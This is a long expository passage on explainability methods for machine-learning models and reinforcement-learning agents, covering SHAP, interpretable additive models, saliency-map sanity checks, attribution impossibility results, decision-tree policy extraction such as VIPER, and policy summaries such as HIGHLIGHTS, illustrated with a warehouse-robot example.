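The scores of 30 for A and 20 for B add up to 50, but an operator could easily mistake A's score for the effect of adding or removing A. Adding A to the empty case raises the output by 20, and removing A from the full case lowers it by 40, so neither change moves the output by 30. On their own, A and B add 20 and 10. The remaining 20 points appear only when both are present, and the Shapley value splits them equally between A and B.

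Lundberg and Lee proved that Shapley values are the only way of scoring features that has three properties they wanted. The scores must add up to the prediction (local accuracy), an absent feature must score zero (missingness), and a feature's score must not fall if the model changes so that the feature contributes more (consistency). The proof gives anyone who wants those properties a good reason to prefer Shapley values, but it doesn't show that an operator needs them.

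Exact Shapley values take a lot of computation because the number of feature combinations doubles with each added feature, from 1,024 for ten features to over a billion for thirty. SHAP therefore usually estimates them. *Robustness and Usefulness in AI Explanation Methods* (2022) explains that the general-purpose version, Kernel SHAP, adapts LIME's linear fit and assumes that the features are independent and the model is linear.

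The assumption about independence matters because most models can't run with an input missing. SHAP has to fill the gap with values from other cases, and there are two ways to choose them. Take an approach to aisle 7 with a pallet in the aisle and daylight on the floor, where the policy turns off. It turned in 198 of 1,000 approaches, so its average output is 0.198, and there is 0.802 to divide:

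| How the module fills in a missing feature | Score for pallet | Score for daylight |
|---|---|---|
| At random from all approaches | 0 | 0.80 |
| At random from approaches that match the known feature | 0.37 | 0.43 |

Random filling gives the right answer, because the policy ignores pallets. With matched filling, daylight is 94% likely when there is a pallet (190 of 202 approaches), so the pallet gets credit for predicting the daylight. Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, list among SHAP's known failures that the version with matched filling can give a high score to a feature that has no effect on the model. But random filling runs the model on combinations that may never have appeared in training.

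### Models that need no surrogate

Developers can avoid these problems by training a model that people can read. One kind is a short rule list, a sequence of if-then rules in which the first rule that applies decides the output. Another is a generalised additive model, which scores each feature separately and adds up the scores:

g(E[y]) = β₀ + f₁(x₁) + f₂(x₂) + … + fₚ(xₚ).

When the model predicts a risk, the left-hand side is the log odds, β₀ is a baseline, and each f is a curve that the training program fits to the data. A doctor can see from the curve for age exactly how much age adds to the risk at 50 or at 85. The curves play the same role as SHAP's scores, but the model computes its output from them, so they are faithful by construction, as MYCIN's rules were.

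*Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) explains why understanding a model's predictions mattered for pneumonia patients. In the mid-1990s, a project to reduce healthcare costs trained several models to predict which patients would die, so that hospitals could admit those at high risk and treat the rest as outpatients. Neural networks were the most accurate. A less accurate method learned rules, including one that asthma lowers the risk of dying from pneumonia.

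The rule was true of the data because hospitals usually sent pneumonia patients with asthma straight to intensive care, where treatment was so effective that they died less often than other pneumonia patients. A program that used the rule to decide whom to admit would have sent patients with asthma home without the care that had protected them.

The researchers assumed that the networks had learned the same pattern. They could have fixed it, for example by retraining without the asthma patients, but they had no way to know what else needed fixing. If pregnant women had also received prompt treatment, a network could have learned that pregnancy lowers the risk. The project used logistic regression instead, a simpler method that let anyone find and change the weight given to asthma.

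Caruana and colleagues returned to one of the project's data sets, with 14,199 patients and 46 features, to test whether an additive model would have reduced accuracy. They measured accuracy by AUC, the chance that a model predicts a higher risk for a random patient who died than for a random patient who survived.

| Model | AUC |
|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 0.843 |
| Random forest (many decision trees combined) | 0.846 |
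| LogitBoost (many small models combined) | 0.849 |
| Additive model | 0.854 |
| Additive model with 10 pairs of features | 0.858 |

The readable models performed slightly better, but the table includes no neural network. The additive model had also learned that asthma lowers the risk. Its curves for chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain showed the same effect, which researchers on the original project had not noticed. An expert can remove or redraw any of these curves without retraining the model. Each curve averages zero over the training patients, so removing one doesn't bias the overall level of the predictions.

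Such a pattern can be a fault for one use of a model but not for another. Caruana (2022) points out in a later talk that the unrepaired model is a good one for health insurers, who want to know what will happen to patients under the care they receive. It needs repair only before doctors use it to choose that care. An explanation can reveal the pattern, but people have to know the intended use to recognise that it is dangerous.

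Additive models get harder to read as they grow. For a second problem, predicting which patients would return to hospital within 30 days, the model had 4,456 terms. Caruana and colleagues sorted them for each patient by how much they added to the risk and examined the top six. For one patient with a predicted risk of 93%, the top terms were mostly counts of recent hospital stays. The full model is still open to inspection, but nobody is likely to read all of it, so a dangerous term could go unnoticed.

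### Rudin's case and the replies to it

Cases like this support Rudin's call for interpretable models in high-stakes decisions. She argues that a post hoc explanation must be wrong somewhere, and that if it makes a black box seem acceptable, developers have less reason to look for a model that needs no explanation. *The Secrets of Machine Learning* (2019) adds that most people who use machine learning never try to build an interpretable model, and that the field developed around low-stakes tasks such as online advertising, where a few errors do little harm. It also questions whether high-stakes decisions ever require a black box.

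Whether they do depends on how much accuracy the readable model gives up, which varies by problem. On the pneumonia data, the additive model was no less accurate than the random forest. On heart disease, C4.5's tree was 13.5 points less accurate than the network. But Craven and Shavlik's results also suggest using the extracted tree in place of the network, a compromise that fits Rudin's argument well. The extracted tree would have been between 1.4 and 3 points less accurate than the network on the four problems. Since it would have made the decisions itself, it would also have been a faithful account of them.

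Ribeiro and colleagues had defended explaining opaque models two years before Rudin wrote. They thought that readable models gave up flexibility, accuracy or efficiency, and noted that a linear model with five to ten features is useless for classifying text. They accepted that only a full description of a model can be completely faithful to it, and asked only that an explanation be right near the case in question. Such an explanation leaves out how the model behaves elsewhere, but that does not make it wrong.

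Rudin's rule also has a practical difficulty, because a safety inspector who arrives after a collision has to investigate the robot that was involved, whatever model its makers should have chosen. An explanation doesn't have to be complete to help with this work. A few photographs made the husky classifier's reliance on snow obvious, and anyone could have confirmed it by testing the classifier on a husky in snow.

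This defence supports using post hoc explanations to find a model's faults, but not to certify that it has none. In Lakkaraju and Bastani's experiment, an explanation that hid the bail classifier's use of race and gender led law students to approve the classifier. Rudin's argument is therefore strongest where an organisation wants to use a post hoc explanation as evidence that a black box is safe to deploy.

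### Randomisation checks on saliency maps

For image classifiers, the most common explanation is a saliency map, a picture that highlights the pixels that mattered to the output. The simplest kind shows the gradient, which is how much a small change in each pixel would change the score for a class. Researchers had often judged these maps by whether they looked sensible. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues, 2018) instead tested whether the maps depended on what the network had learned.

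The first check was to replace the network's trained parameters with random numbers, one layer at a time from the output end, and recompute the map after each step. Randomizing the parameters erases what the network learned, so a map that explains the trained network should change a great deal.

In the other check, they shuffled the labels to break their connection to the images, trained a network on the shuffled set until it had memorised more than 95% of the labels, and compared its maps with those of a network trained on the correct labels. If a CT scan's map looked the same whether the network had been trained on the real diagnoses or randomly reassigned ones, the map could not be explaining how scans relate to diagnoses.

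Gradient maps passed both checks. So did GradCAM, which produces a coarser map from the last convolutional layer, the last layer that still records where things are in the image. Guided backpropagation failed. This variant of the gradient discards negative values as it works back through the network, which makes its maps crisper, but the maps stayed the same however many layers Adebayo and colleagues randomised. The maps from Guided GradCAM, which combines guided backpropagation with GradCAM, also stayed the same.

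Integrated gradients had a mixed result. This method adds up gradients along a path from a baseline, such as a black image, to the real image, and multiplies the total by the difference between the two. After the top layers were randomized, the new scores had almost no correlation with the original ones, because many had changed sign. But a viewer could still make out the bird in the explanation, because the multiplication had copied the image into it.

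Adebayo and colleagues also ran an edge detector on the same photographs. An edge detector outlines sharp changes in brightness and uses no trained model, yet its pictures closely resembled some of the saliency maps. People who see the outline of a bird next to the label "bird" tend to accept the outline as the reason for the label.

*Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) found that the results of the randomisation check depend on the images. When pictures contained two objects, only one of which determined the label, guided backpropagation highlighted the correct object and passed the check. One plausible reason is that every method highlights much the same thing in a photograph with a single object, so even an uninformative map resembles a good one. A failed check is therefore weaker evidence against a method in general, but an operator still shouldn't rely on that method for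 images like those on which it failed.

Researchers still use the checks. *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) applied the parameter check to HiT, an image classifier designed to be interpretable patch by patch. HiT's maps changed greatly after randomisation, so they depend on the trained parameters, unlike the output of an edge detector. However, a map can depend on the parameters and still highlight the wrong patches. Greying out the highlighted patches and running the classifier again would be a more direct test.

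### What an attribution cannot settle

Bilodeau and colleagues prove that two conclusions operators often draw from feature attributions do not follow for a large family of methods that includes SHAP and integrated gradients. The first is that a positive attribution for income means a higher income would raise the applicant's score, and the second is that a zero attribution means income makes no difference.

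Their theorem covers methods that are both *complete* and *linear*. A method is complete if its scores add up to the model's output minus the model's average output over some baseline cases. It is linear if, for any model that adds up a separate function of each feature, it gives each feature the score that feature would get from its own function alone. Many people consider these properties advantages of SHAP.

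The case of a single feature shows why completeness causes trouble. Suppose two lenders score applicants by income, the applicant earns £40,000, and the baseline is an income of zero:

| | Score at £0 | Score at £30,000 | Score at £40,000 | Score at £50,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lender 1 | 30 | 45 | 50 | 55 |
| Lender 2 | 30 | 60 | 50 | 40 |

A complete method has to give income a score of 50 − 30 = +20 for both lenders. But a raise would help the applicant with Lender 1 and hurt her with Lender 2. The attribution correctly divides up the difference from the baseline, but the applicant wanted to know how a raise would affect her application.

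The theorem extends this to any number of features under two assumptions. The baseline must include some cases outside the neighbourhood the user is asking about, and the family of models must be flexible enough to combine any behaviour inside that neighbourhood with straight-line pieces outside it. Neural networks of moderate size satisfy the second assumption. Someone could then give the attribution any value they liked by changing the model's behaviour far from the applicant while keeping its behaviour nearby fixed.

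Now suppose a user has to decide from the attribution alone whether the score rises or falls with income near this applicant. Call the user's success rate on falling models the sensitivity and the success rate on rising models the specificity, each in the worst case. Bilodeau and colleagues prove that

specificity ≤ 1 − sensitivity.

The two rates can therefore add up to at most 1, which tossing a coin also achieves. The same limit applies to deciding whether the model responds to a feature at all, for example whether an X-ray classifier uses a watermark.

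This is a worst-case result, and the methods might work better on trained networks than on the models constructed for the theorem. Bilodeau and colleagues tested this on five tabular data sets and three image data sets, with ten networks for each. SHAP and integrated gradients performed close to random guessing in almost every experiment. Plain gradients and LIME sometimes did much better on the tabular data, probably because those networks had learned fairly simple functions, but every method was near chance on the images. The image tests scored individual pixels, whereas an operator would more often ask about a whole object.

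*Sum-of-Parts* (2023) proves a related result, that scores for single features can fail in much simpler models even when there is only one group of correlated features. It proposes scoring groups of features together instead, and proves a positive result for group scores. In the warehouse, a group score could cover pallet and daylight together, but the supervisor couldn't tell from it which of them makes the robot turn.

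Using attributions to predict a model's behaviour is safest when the model is close to linear, because all the common methods then recover that behaviour. The gradient is also reliable for very small changes to one feature. For other cases, Bilodeau and colleagues recommend deciding exactly what the user needs to know and running the model on altered inputs until the answer is clear. They calculate how many runs this takes if the output can't change faster than the input. By their formula, five runs give a 92% chance of detecting whether a 5% change in one feature can move the output by 1%. For ten features that change together, the number of runs rises to roughly 20,000.

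That is a lot of runs for a physical robot, but a reasonable number for a policy in a simulator. Many of an operator's questions need far fewer runs, and a single trial with the dock door shut would answer the question about the pallet.

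## Readable copies and summaries of a learned policy, from 2018

By running a policy on altered inputs, operators can answer one question at a time. A firm deciding whether to buy fifty warehouse robots needs a global explanation, which also covers situations nobody has thought to ask about. A module can provide this as a readable copy of the whole policy or a short selection of clips from the robot's runs.

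A policy is harder to copy than a classifier because each action affects what the agent faces next. If a decision tree imitates the robot's network closely but steers slightly too far to the left, the robot drifts towards the shelves and into positions the network never reached. The tree has no examples of what to do there, so a small error can lead to a crash.

### VIPER: copying the choices that matter most

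Bastani, Pu and Solar-Lezama (2018), in *Verifiable Reinforcement Learning via Policy Extraction*, deal with this problem by running the tree while they are still training it. Their algorithm, VIPER, works as follows:

1. Run the trained network and record each state it visits, along with the action it takes.
2. Resample the records so that states where a wrong action would be costly appear more often.
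3. Fit a decision tree to the resampled records.
4. Run the tree, label every state it reaches with the action the network would have taken there, and add these to the records.
5. Repeat from step 2 for a fixed number of rounds, then keep the best tree.

Except for the resampling, this is an older imitation method called DAGGER. To decide how often a state should appear, VIPER uses Q-values. A Q-value is the total future reward an agent expects if it takes a given action in a given situation. The weight of a state s is

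w(s) = V(s) − min over a of Q(s, a),

where V(s) is the future reward the network expects from its own choice. If the network always picks the action with the highest Q-value, the weight is the best Q-value minus the worst. Here are two states with invented numbers:

| | Clear aisle | Person five metres ahead |
|---|---|---|
| Q-value of driving on | 80 | −430 |
| Q-value of slowing down | 78 | 40 |
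| Q-value of stopping | 77 | 70 |
| Weight | 80 − 77 = 3 | 70 − (−430) = 500 |
| Visits in the records | 1,000 | 10 |
| Share of the records | 99% | 1% |
| Share after resampling | 37.5% | 62.5% |

A tree that always drove on would hit people, yet it would match the network in 99% of the original records. After resampling, the same tree would be wrong in 62.5% of the examples, which makes the fitting program much more likely to add a test for people.

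Bastani and colleagues also construct a small task in which the copy with higher fidelity to the network performs worse. That copy differs from the network in only one state but earns no reward, while the other differs in almost every state and earns nearly the maximum. They prove a performance guarantee for a general version of the weighted method, but the proof doesn't cover decision trees, so the evidence for VIPER itself comes from experiments.

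On the Atari game Pong, VIPER trained a decision tree to copy a network that won every point. The network played from screen images, whereas the tree received the positions and movements of the ball and paddle as numbers. The tree also won every point and had 769 nodes, counting both tests and final actions. DAGGER without the weighting needed 7,967 nodes to play as well. A VIPER tree that scored 20 out of 21 needed only 127 nodes, about a sixth as many as the VIPER tree that won every point.

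### What a solver could prove

Bastani and colleagues wanted trees mainly because software can verify them. A program called a solver searches for any situation that would violate a stated property, and if none can exist, the property is proved. They obtained these results:

| Task | Tree | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Atari Pong | 769 nodes | The size of input change that leaves the action the same, at five states |
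| Simplified Pong, with a wall as the opponent | 31 nodes | The tree never loses, after a repair |
| Cart-pole (balancing a pole on a moving cart) | 3 nodes | The pole stays up for the first ten steps, using simplified physics |
| Cart-pole, copied from a conventional controller | 3 nodes, with a formula for each outcome | The pole returns to balance from any state very close to upright |

The Atari check took under 3 seconds per state. For a comparable neural network, a leading verification tool took 12 to 649 seconds on four of the states and had not finished the fifth after an hour.

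Proofs can reveal faults that testing misses. In simplified Pong, the tree had played perfectly in 50 test games, but the solver found that when the ball started near the edge of the screen, the paddle could move back and forth and miss it. The original network did not lose from that position, though Bastani and colleagues could not tell whether it had other faults. They fixed the tree by adding one test at the top that chose a safer action, and the solver then proved that the tree never loses. Lengthening the paddle slightly also worked.

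A proof covers only the property being checked. The first cart-pole networks and trees kept the pole from falling but did not bring it back to balance, because the reward did not require it. The team therefore copied a conventional controller for the last result.

### Policies written as short programs

*Programmatically Interpretable Reinforcement Learning* (Verma, Murali and colleagues, 2018) expresses policies in a small programming language. Engineers supply a sketch, an outline of the program with gaps for conditions and numbers. A search then fills the gaps so that the program imitates a trained network. The situations used for this comparison come to include ones that the program itself gets into, much as in VIPER.

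They used this method to drive a simulated racing car. In one of the resulting programs, the rule for acceleration uses only two of the 29 sensors. If the car is within 0.001 of the centre line (on a scale from −1 to 1), the program aims for an engine speed of 0.44, and otherwise for 0.40. Both branches then apply the same formula:

acceleration = 3.97 × (target − current engine speed) + 0.01 × (sum of recent differences from the target) + 48.79 × (previous − current engine speed).

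An engineer would recognise this as a standard controller, of the kind used in thermostats and cruise control, partly because the sketch already specified the controller's form. Without a sketch, twelve hours of searching produced no program that could finish a lap on either track.

The program was slower than the network on the tracks used for training but could also drive on new ones:

| Track | Network's lap time | Program's lap time |
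|---|---|---|
| CG-Speedway-1 (training) | 0:54 | 1:02 |
| Aalborg (training) | 1:50 | 2:39 |
| CG Track 2 (new) | Crashed after 1,608 m | 1:41 |
| E-Road (new) | Crashed after 1,902 m | 1:52 |
| Alpine 2 (new) | Crashed after 1,688 m | 3:17 |
| Ruudskogen (new) | Crashed after 3,232 m | 3:20 |

Verma and colleagues credit the sketch for the program's better results on the new tracks. But the program also drove more cautiously and steered much more smoothly, so a network trained to drive cautiously might have done better on those tracks too.

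Recent work has tried to reduce how much of the program people have to design. In *Code to Control* (2026), a language model writes and revises the controllers for six Atari games, using 120 calls to the model in total. Revisions were sometimes worse than the good ones before them, so the method has to keep the best program it has found. Programs learned by other means are still limited by the language they are written in. According to *DiPRL* (2026), if the best strategy needs a loop and the language has none, its method may settle for a readable program that performs less well.

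### Trees trained directly on reward

Training the tree directly on the reward avoids copying. This is difficult because reinforcement learning usually improves a policy through many small adjustments, and a test such as "is the speed below 2?" has only two results. Moving the threshold slightly usually changes nothing, so the training program gets no information about which direction is better.

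Marton, Grams and colleagues (2024) avoid this with a method called SYMPOL, described in *Mitigating Information Loss in Tree-Based Reinforcement Learning via Direct Optimization*. The tree uses ordinary yes-or-no tests when it acts, but the training program treats them as gradual when it calculates the adjustments. A separate neural network estimates future rewards during training but is not part of the finished policy.

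They compared SYMPOL with a neural network and with a tree copied from a network by a simplified version of VIPER. Higher scores are better:

| Task | Neural network | SYMPOL tree | Copied tree |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cart-pole | 500 | 500 | 476 |
| Acrobot (swinging up a two-part arm) | −72 | −80 | −75 |
| Lunar lander | 241 | −57 | −150 |
| Mountain car | 95 | 94 | 96 |
| Pendulum | −191 | −323 | −854 |

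SYMPOL's trees averaged about 50 nodes, and the copied trees about 292. On three of the tasks, a readable tree performs as well as the network or only slightly worse, but on the lunar lander both kinds of tree score far below it. Marton and colleagues think trees suit worlds made of distinct objects better than continuous physics. In one grid world with lava to avoid, SYMPOL scored 0.953 and the network 0.760.

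Reading a tree was also enough to reveal a fault that its score did not show. In another grid world, an agent had to go round some lava to reach a goal that was always in the top right corner. SYMPOL solved it consistently, but the tree contained no test for the goal. The agent had learned to follow the wall and avoid the lava, which happened to lead to the corner. When Marton and colleagues moved the goal and the lava, the agent got stuck, as did the neural networks. After they retrained with random positions, the new tree did contain a test for the goal. The warehouse robot's reliance on daylight was the same kind of fault.

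### When a tree is too large to read

A tree of 769 nodes contains 384 tests. Bastani and colleagues limited their Pong trees to a depth of 16, so an operator could follow the path to a single action, but few people could tell from the whole tree how it plays. For half-cheetah, a simulated running robot, VIPER's tree had 9,757 nodes and scored 4,014, compared with 4,189 for the network. A tree that large is useful to a solver but hardly readable.

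The trees may be larger than necessary. *Optimal Decision Tree Policies for Markov Decision Processes* (2023) finds that VIPER's trees do not achieve the best possible trade-off between size and performance. *Interpretable reinforcement learning with decision-tree pruning* (2026) copies a network into a tree and then removes branches. Searching directly for the best small tree is difficult. According to *SPOT* (2025), the number of possible trees grows so fast with depth that checking them all is feasible only in very small cases.

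Designers generally choose the size limit by judgement. *Scheduling That Speaks* (2026), which learns programs for scheduling jobs, caps their depth at four because large programs are hard to understand, though deeper ones can perform better. When two programs have lap times within a second of each other, Verma and colleagues prefer the one with fewer branches. They consider interpretability hard to demonstrate by experiment. Marton and colleagues counted nodes but did not test readers. A low node count is therefore weak evidence that an operator will understand a policy.

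Readability depends on the inputs as well as on size. These trees and programs use named quantities such as speed and position, and a tree that tested individual pixels would be unreadable at any size. A warehouse robot that steers by camera would first need other software to detect pallets and people, and that software is usually another neural network.

### Explaining with the copy or acting on it

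A readable copy, such as a decision tree, can stay beside the network as a surrogate, or it can replace the network and control the machine. A tree that differs from the network can give a false explanation of the machine's actions while the network is in control, but the same tree explains them accurately if it chooses the actions itself.

The pallet rule is a false explanation of the warehouse robot's network. But if engineers install the rule as the policy, the robot will turn off the aisle because of pallets. Its behaviour changes in the 20 approaches out of 1,000 where the rule and the network disagree. It avoids the pallet in the 12 approaches where a pallet is there but the dock door is shut, and it drives through in the 8 where the door is open and the aisle is clear.

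The proof that the simplified Pong tree never loses applies to a machine only if the tree controls it. If the tree had only explained the network, an operator would have read about a fault near the edge of the screen that the network did not have there, and adding a test to the tree would not have changed how the network played.

If the machine acts on the copy, the explanation is faithful, but the machine also has the copy's faults. *Iterative Bounding MDPs* (2021) points out that an extracted tree performs poorly when no tree approximates the network well. When a small tree earns about as much reward as the network, as on cart-pole, there is little reason to keep the network. On the lunar lander, the tree would lose too much reward to replace the network, so it can serve only as an explanation.

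In that case, the main danger is in rare states. A copy can agree with the network in nearly all the states the network has visited and still be wrong about an emergency that the records barely cover. A module can run the copy alongside the network and alert the operator whenever they choose different actions. A disagreement means the explanation is wrong at that moment, but the explanation can also be wrong when the two agree, as the pallet rule shows.

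### HIGHLIGHTS: showing the decisive moments

An operator can also watch the agent instead of reading a copy of its policy. Most of what it does is uneventful, so a module has to choose what to show. Amir and Amir (2018), in *HIGHLIGHTS*, select the moments when the choice of action matters most. They define the importance of a state as

I(s) = max over a of Q(s, a) − min over a of Q(s, a).

For a network that picks the action with the highest Q-value, this importance equals VIPER's weight. In the invented warehouse example, the state with a person in the aisle has an importance of 500 and the state with a clear aisle has 3, so the operator would see how the robot responds to the person.

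Amir and Amir tried this on three agents that played the video game Ms. Pac-Man. The agents had trained for 200, 400 and 2,000 games and scored 2,262, 2,732 and 3,826 points on average. HIGHLIGHTS ran each agent through 50 games and kept five clips, each 40 consecutive states long, around the most important moments. Forty people recruited online watched clips of two agents at a time, without seeing the scores, and chose one to play on their behalf. They earned ten cents for each correct choice.

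People's odds of choosing the better agent were 12 times as high with HIGHLIGHTS as with clips from the start of play, and 2.4 times as high as with random clips. The opening clips were especially misleading about the best agent, which seemed to take more risks early on. The advantage of HIGHLIGHTS over random clips was significant only when people compared the 400-game agent with the 2,000-game one.

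In a repeat with 48 people, the advantage over random clips was clearer, with the odds of a correct choice 3.1 times as high. The repeat also tested HIGHLIGHTS-DIV, a version that limits repetition in the summary by comparing each new clip with the most similar one already chosen. For the two weakest agents, which were the hardest to tell apart, the odds of a correct choice were 4.2 times as high with HIGHLIGHTS-DIV as with the basic version.

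People's confidence was a poor guide to their accuracy. In the middle comparison of the first experiment, they were more accurate with HIGHLIGHTS than with random clips but felt no more confident. Amir and Amir suggest that people who see a short summary don't know what it has left out.

The selection relies on the agent's Q-values, which Amir and Amir acknowledge as a weakness because a poor agent may not recognise an important state. Suppose the warehouse robot's network does not detect pallets and so predicts no collision when the dock door is shut. It may give driving on and turning off similar Q-values, and HIGHLIGHTS will then leave out the moment the supervisor most needs to see. VIPER's weighting has the same weakness. The formula also counts the worst available action even if no agent would consider it.

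### Later summaries

Agents of very different ability may act alike in the moments both rate as important. *I Don't Think So* (2021) therefore summarises where agents disagree, which suits a buyer choosing between two robots. *Integrating Policy Summaries with Reward Decomposition for Explaining Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2022) combines HIGHLIGHTS clips with a breakdown of the reward the agent expects.

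Other researchers have replaced the clips with text. In *From Actions to Words* (2025), people compared summaries written by a language model with HIGHLIGHTS-DIV clips of three agents in a grid world. They preferred the text and identified the agents from it at least as well as from the clips. But one agent pursued the goal, one was short-sighted and one moved at random, so the differences were much easier to describe than those between two competent robots. A written summary can also introduce errors, and a reader can't check it without seeing the behaviour.

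Operators of robot fleets need summaries that show how the robots work together. *Explaining Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Policies* (2025) tested a method for producing such summaries with 20 people. They answered questions about coordination better with the new summaries than with a baseline. They rated the new summaries slightly more complete but not significantly better in other respects, so ratings alone would have understated the benefit.

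Operators can also choose the clips themselves. *Interactive Explanations for Reinforcement-Learning Agents* (2025) describes ASQ-IT, which finds clips of an agent's behaviour in response to a user's query. With a similar tool, the warehouse supervisor could ask for approaches to aisle 7 with a pallet in the way and the dock door shut. She would see from the 12 cases in the records that the robot doesn't turn off for pallets, but she would first have to think of asking about the door.

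## Reasons for a single action, from 2018

The supervisor who sees the robot turn away from aisle 7 wants to know why it made that one turn. A readable copy of the policy may give her a false reason, and with a set of clips she has to guess. Researchers have developed four main ways to explain a single action, using the agent's forecasts of reward, its reaction to a blurred image, a diagram of causes and effects, or the agent's activations.

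### Splitting the reward into types

A Q-value lumps together everything the agent expects to gain or lose by an action. If turning off scores 3 and driving straight on scores 0, the robot turns off, but the totals don't show whether the battery, a possible collision or lost time made the difference. Juozapaitis, Koul and colleagues, in *Explainable Reinforcement Learning via Reward Decomposition*, split the reward into types that people can understand. The agent learns a separate Q-value for each type and adds them up:

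Q(s, a) = Q₁(s, a) + Q₂(s, a) + … + Qₙ(s, a).

Suppose the warehouse robot's reward has three types: progress towards the packing station, collisions and battery use. At the entrance to aisle 7, the network produces these invented scores:

| | Progress | Collision | Battery | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detour | 6 | −1 | −2 | 3 |
| Straight on | 9 | −8 | −1 | 0 |
| Difference | −3 | +7 | −1 | +3 |

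The bottom row contains the answer to the supervisor's question, "Why did it not go straight on?" Going straight on is 3 points better for progress and 1 point better for the battery, a total of 4. The detour is 7 points better for collisions, which alone outweighs those 4 points.

Collision risk is therefore the minimum sufficient explanation, the smallest set of advantages that together outweigh all the disadvantages. It is also the only advantage in this example, so nothing is left out. If the reward had a fourth type, traffic, and the detour were 2 points better on it, the explanation would still include only collisions, because their 7-point advantage alone outweighs the 4 points of disadvantages. If the collision advantage were only 3 points, the explanation would need both, for a total of 5. The rule is most useful when a reward has a dozen types and a full chart would be tedious to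 read.

The method needs a separate Q-value for each type of reward, which an ordinary agent doesn't have. *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (2022) notes that the designer splits the reward before the agent starts learning. The explanation is faithful to the last step of the decision because the agent chooses by adding these numbers. Developers could also estimate separate scores for a finished policy, but those scores would describe where its actions lead, not necessarily how the policy chose them.

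Even a faithful comparison can mislead, because the scores are predictions. The −8 means the network predicts collisions if the robot drives on, and the supervisor will naturally assume that it has detected an obstacle. If the network had instead learned to predict collisions whenever daylight falls on the floor, the module would still report "collision risk", which would describe the sum correctly without revealing the fault. The supervisor needs to know what in the camera image produced the −8.

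### Blurring the screen

Greydanus, Koul and colleagues (2017), in *Visualizing and Understanding Atari Agents*, find the parts of an image that matter by blurring them one at a time. For each location, their method mixes the current frame I with a blurred copy A:

I′ = I × (1 − M) + A × M.

M is close to 1 at the chosen location and falls towards 0 around it, so only that region loses detail. The method then runs the policy on both versions and measures how far its scores for the actions move:

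saliency = ½ × (sum of the squared changes in the scores).

The saliency of a spot is half the sum of the squared changes in the action scores when that spot is blurred. If blurring one spot changes the robot's scores for turning off, waiting and driving on from 2.0, 0.5 and 0.1 to 1.0, 0.5 and 0.6, the spot's saliency is ½ × (1 + 0 + 0.25) = 0.625. Greydanus and colleagues calculated saliency at every fifth pixel and coloured the frame by the results. They made a second map for the agent's estimate of future reward. With a decomposed reward, a module could make a map for the collision score alone.

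The method needs the camera image and the policy's scores, and it works on a finished agent without retraining. It can expose an agent that performs well for a bad reason. To test this, Greydanus and colleagues added "hint pixels" to the top of the screen in three Atari games. The pixels gave away an expert agent's move to some agents and were random for the others. The two groups looked the same in play, but their maps clearly differed in all three games.

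They then showed 31 students videos of one agent of each kind playing Breakout and asked which had the more robust strategy. Without the maps, 15 chose the agent that relied on the hints and 11 the other. With the maps, the split was 8 to 18. In both rounds, 5 couldn't tell. Every student saw the plain videos first, so part of the improvement may have come from a second viewing. Reliance on the hint pixels was also an easy fault to recognise, because the pixels weren't part of the game.

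Saliency maps of weak agents were useful for debugging. In Ms. Pac-Man, several partly trained agents responded to the corridors and hardly at all to the ghosts, so Greydanus and colleagues checked the reward and found that the agent received no penalty when a ghost caught it.

Greydanus and colleagues' interpretation of a strong Pong agent is harder to accept. The agent won more than 95% of its games, often with a shot that the built-in opponent couldn't return. As the ball approached, blurring the agent's own paddle changed its action scores, but blurring the ball had little effect. The researchers concluded that the agent had learned a fixed sequence of moves that exploited a predictable opponent. But they blurred only the current frame, and the agent had a memory of earlier ones, so it may have used that memory to track the ball.

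A blur can also miss the cause of an action. Blurring removes detail, so it would smear the edges of a pallet but barely change the middle of a broad patch of daylight. The warehouse robot's map might therefore highlight only the edge of the light, although the policy depends on the whole patch.

### Changing the game instead of the pixels

Atrey, Clary and Jensen (2019), in *Exploratory Not Explanatory*, examined the conclusions researchers had drawn from saliency maps. They searched 90 papers and found that 11 used the maps as evidence for claims about agents' behaviour, with 46 such claims in total. Forty of the claims went beyond what the maps highlighted and proposed an explanation. Only three came with further experimental evidence.

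After the randomisation checks of the saliency maps themselves, Atrey and colleagues tested the explanations that people base on the maps. They used versions of two Atari games in which they could move objects or change the score. The game itself then drew the altered frame, whereas a blurred frame may be unlike any the network was trained on.

In Breakout, players clear a wall of bricks with a ball, and strong agents often open a tunnel through one side. The tunnel shows up brightly in saliency maps. Atrey and colleagues tested whether this means the agent has learned to aim at tunnels, in which case the highlight should follow the tunnel when the wall moves. When they shifted the bricks sideways, the highlight became weaker on one side and stronger on the other, and shifting the ball and paddle as well did not restore it. The highlight depended on where the tunnel was, so "aims at tunnels"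 was too general a description of what the agent had learned.

In Amidar, a maze game, the maps highlighted the displayed score almost as strongly as the player's figure. The agent may have been using the score to keep its place in a memorised route. Atrey and colleagues froze the score, reset it to zero every few steps, replaced it with random numbers or made it count down from 3,000. The agent earned less reward, usually because it died early, and how much less depended on the change. Yet the score stayed about as bright on the map in every case. The agent was evidently sensitive to the score, but the brightness was almost no help in predicting the effect of a particular change.

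A third claim was that the agent had learned to watch for danger, because enemies seemed to light up more when they were close to the player. This claim failed even before the researchers altered anything, since over 1,000 frames an enemy's brightness was only weakly related to its distance, and the direction of the relation differed from one enemy to the next. Moving the enemies nearer or farther away had no detectable effect on their brightness.

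Atrey and colleagues recommend using saliency maps to form hypotheses and then testing them by experiment. If the warehouse robot's map has a bright patch on the floor, the supervisor has good reason to shut the dock door in the simulator and run the approach again. She shouldn't treat the patch as the explanation, because the map doesn't show what the policy does with that part of the image.

### Causal models for "why" and "why not"

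In *Explainable Reinforcement Learning Through a Causal Lens*, Madumal, Miller and colleagues (2019) present a module that answers "why" and "why not" questions in sentences rather than with a saliency map, using a model of how actions affect the world. They applied it to an agent that played a simplified version of StarCraft II, a war game in which players construct buildings, train units and attack. Their version had four actions and nine variables, such as the number of workers or supply depots.

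People first draw a graph of which variables influence which, with an action attached to each arrow. For example, the numbers of supply depots and barracks influence the size of the army, but only through the action of training units. The graph ends in the variables that bring reward, in this example the enemy units and buildings destroyed. The module then fits an equation to each arrow, using records of what happened after each action during the agent's training. *Explainable Reinforcement Learning via a Causal World Model* (2023) describes the result as a separate causal model for each action, with an equation for every variable, so four actions and nine variables would make 36 equations.

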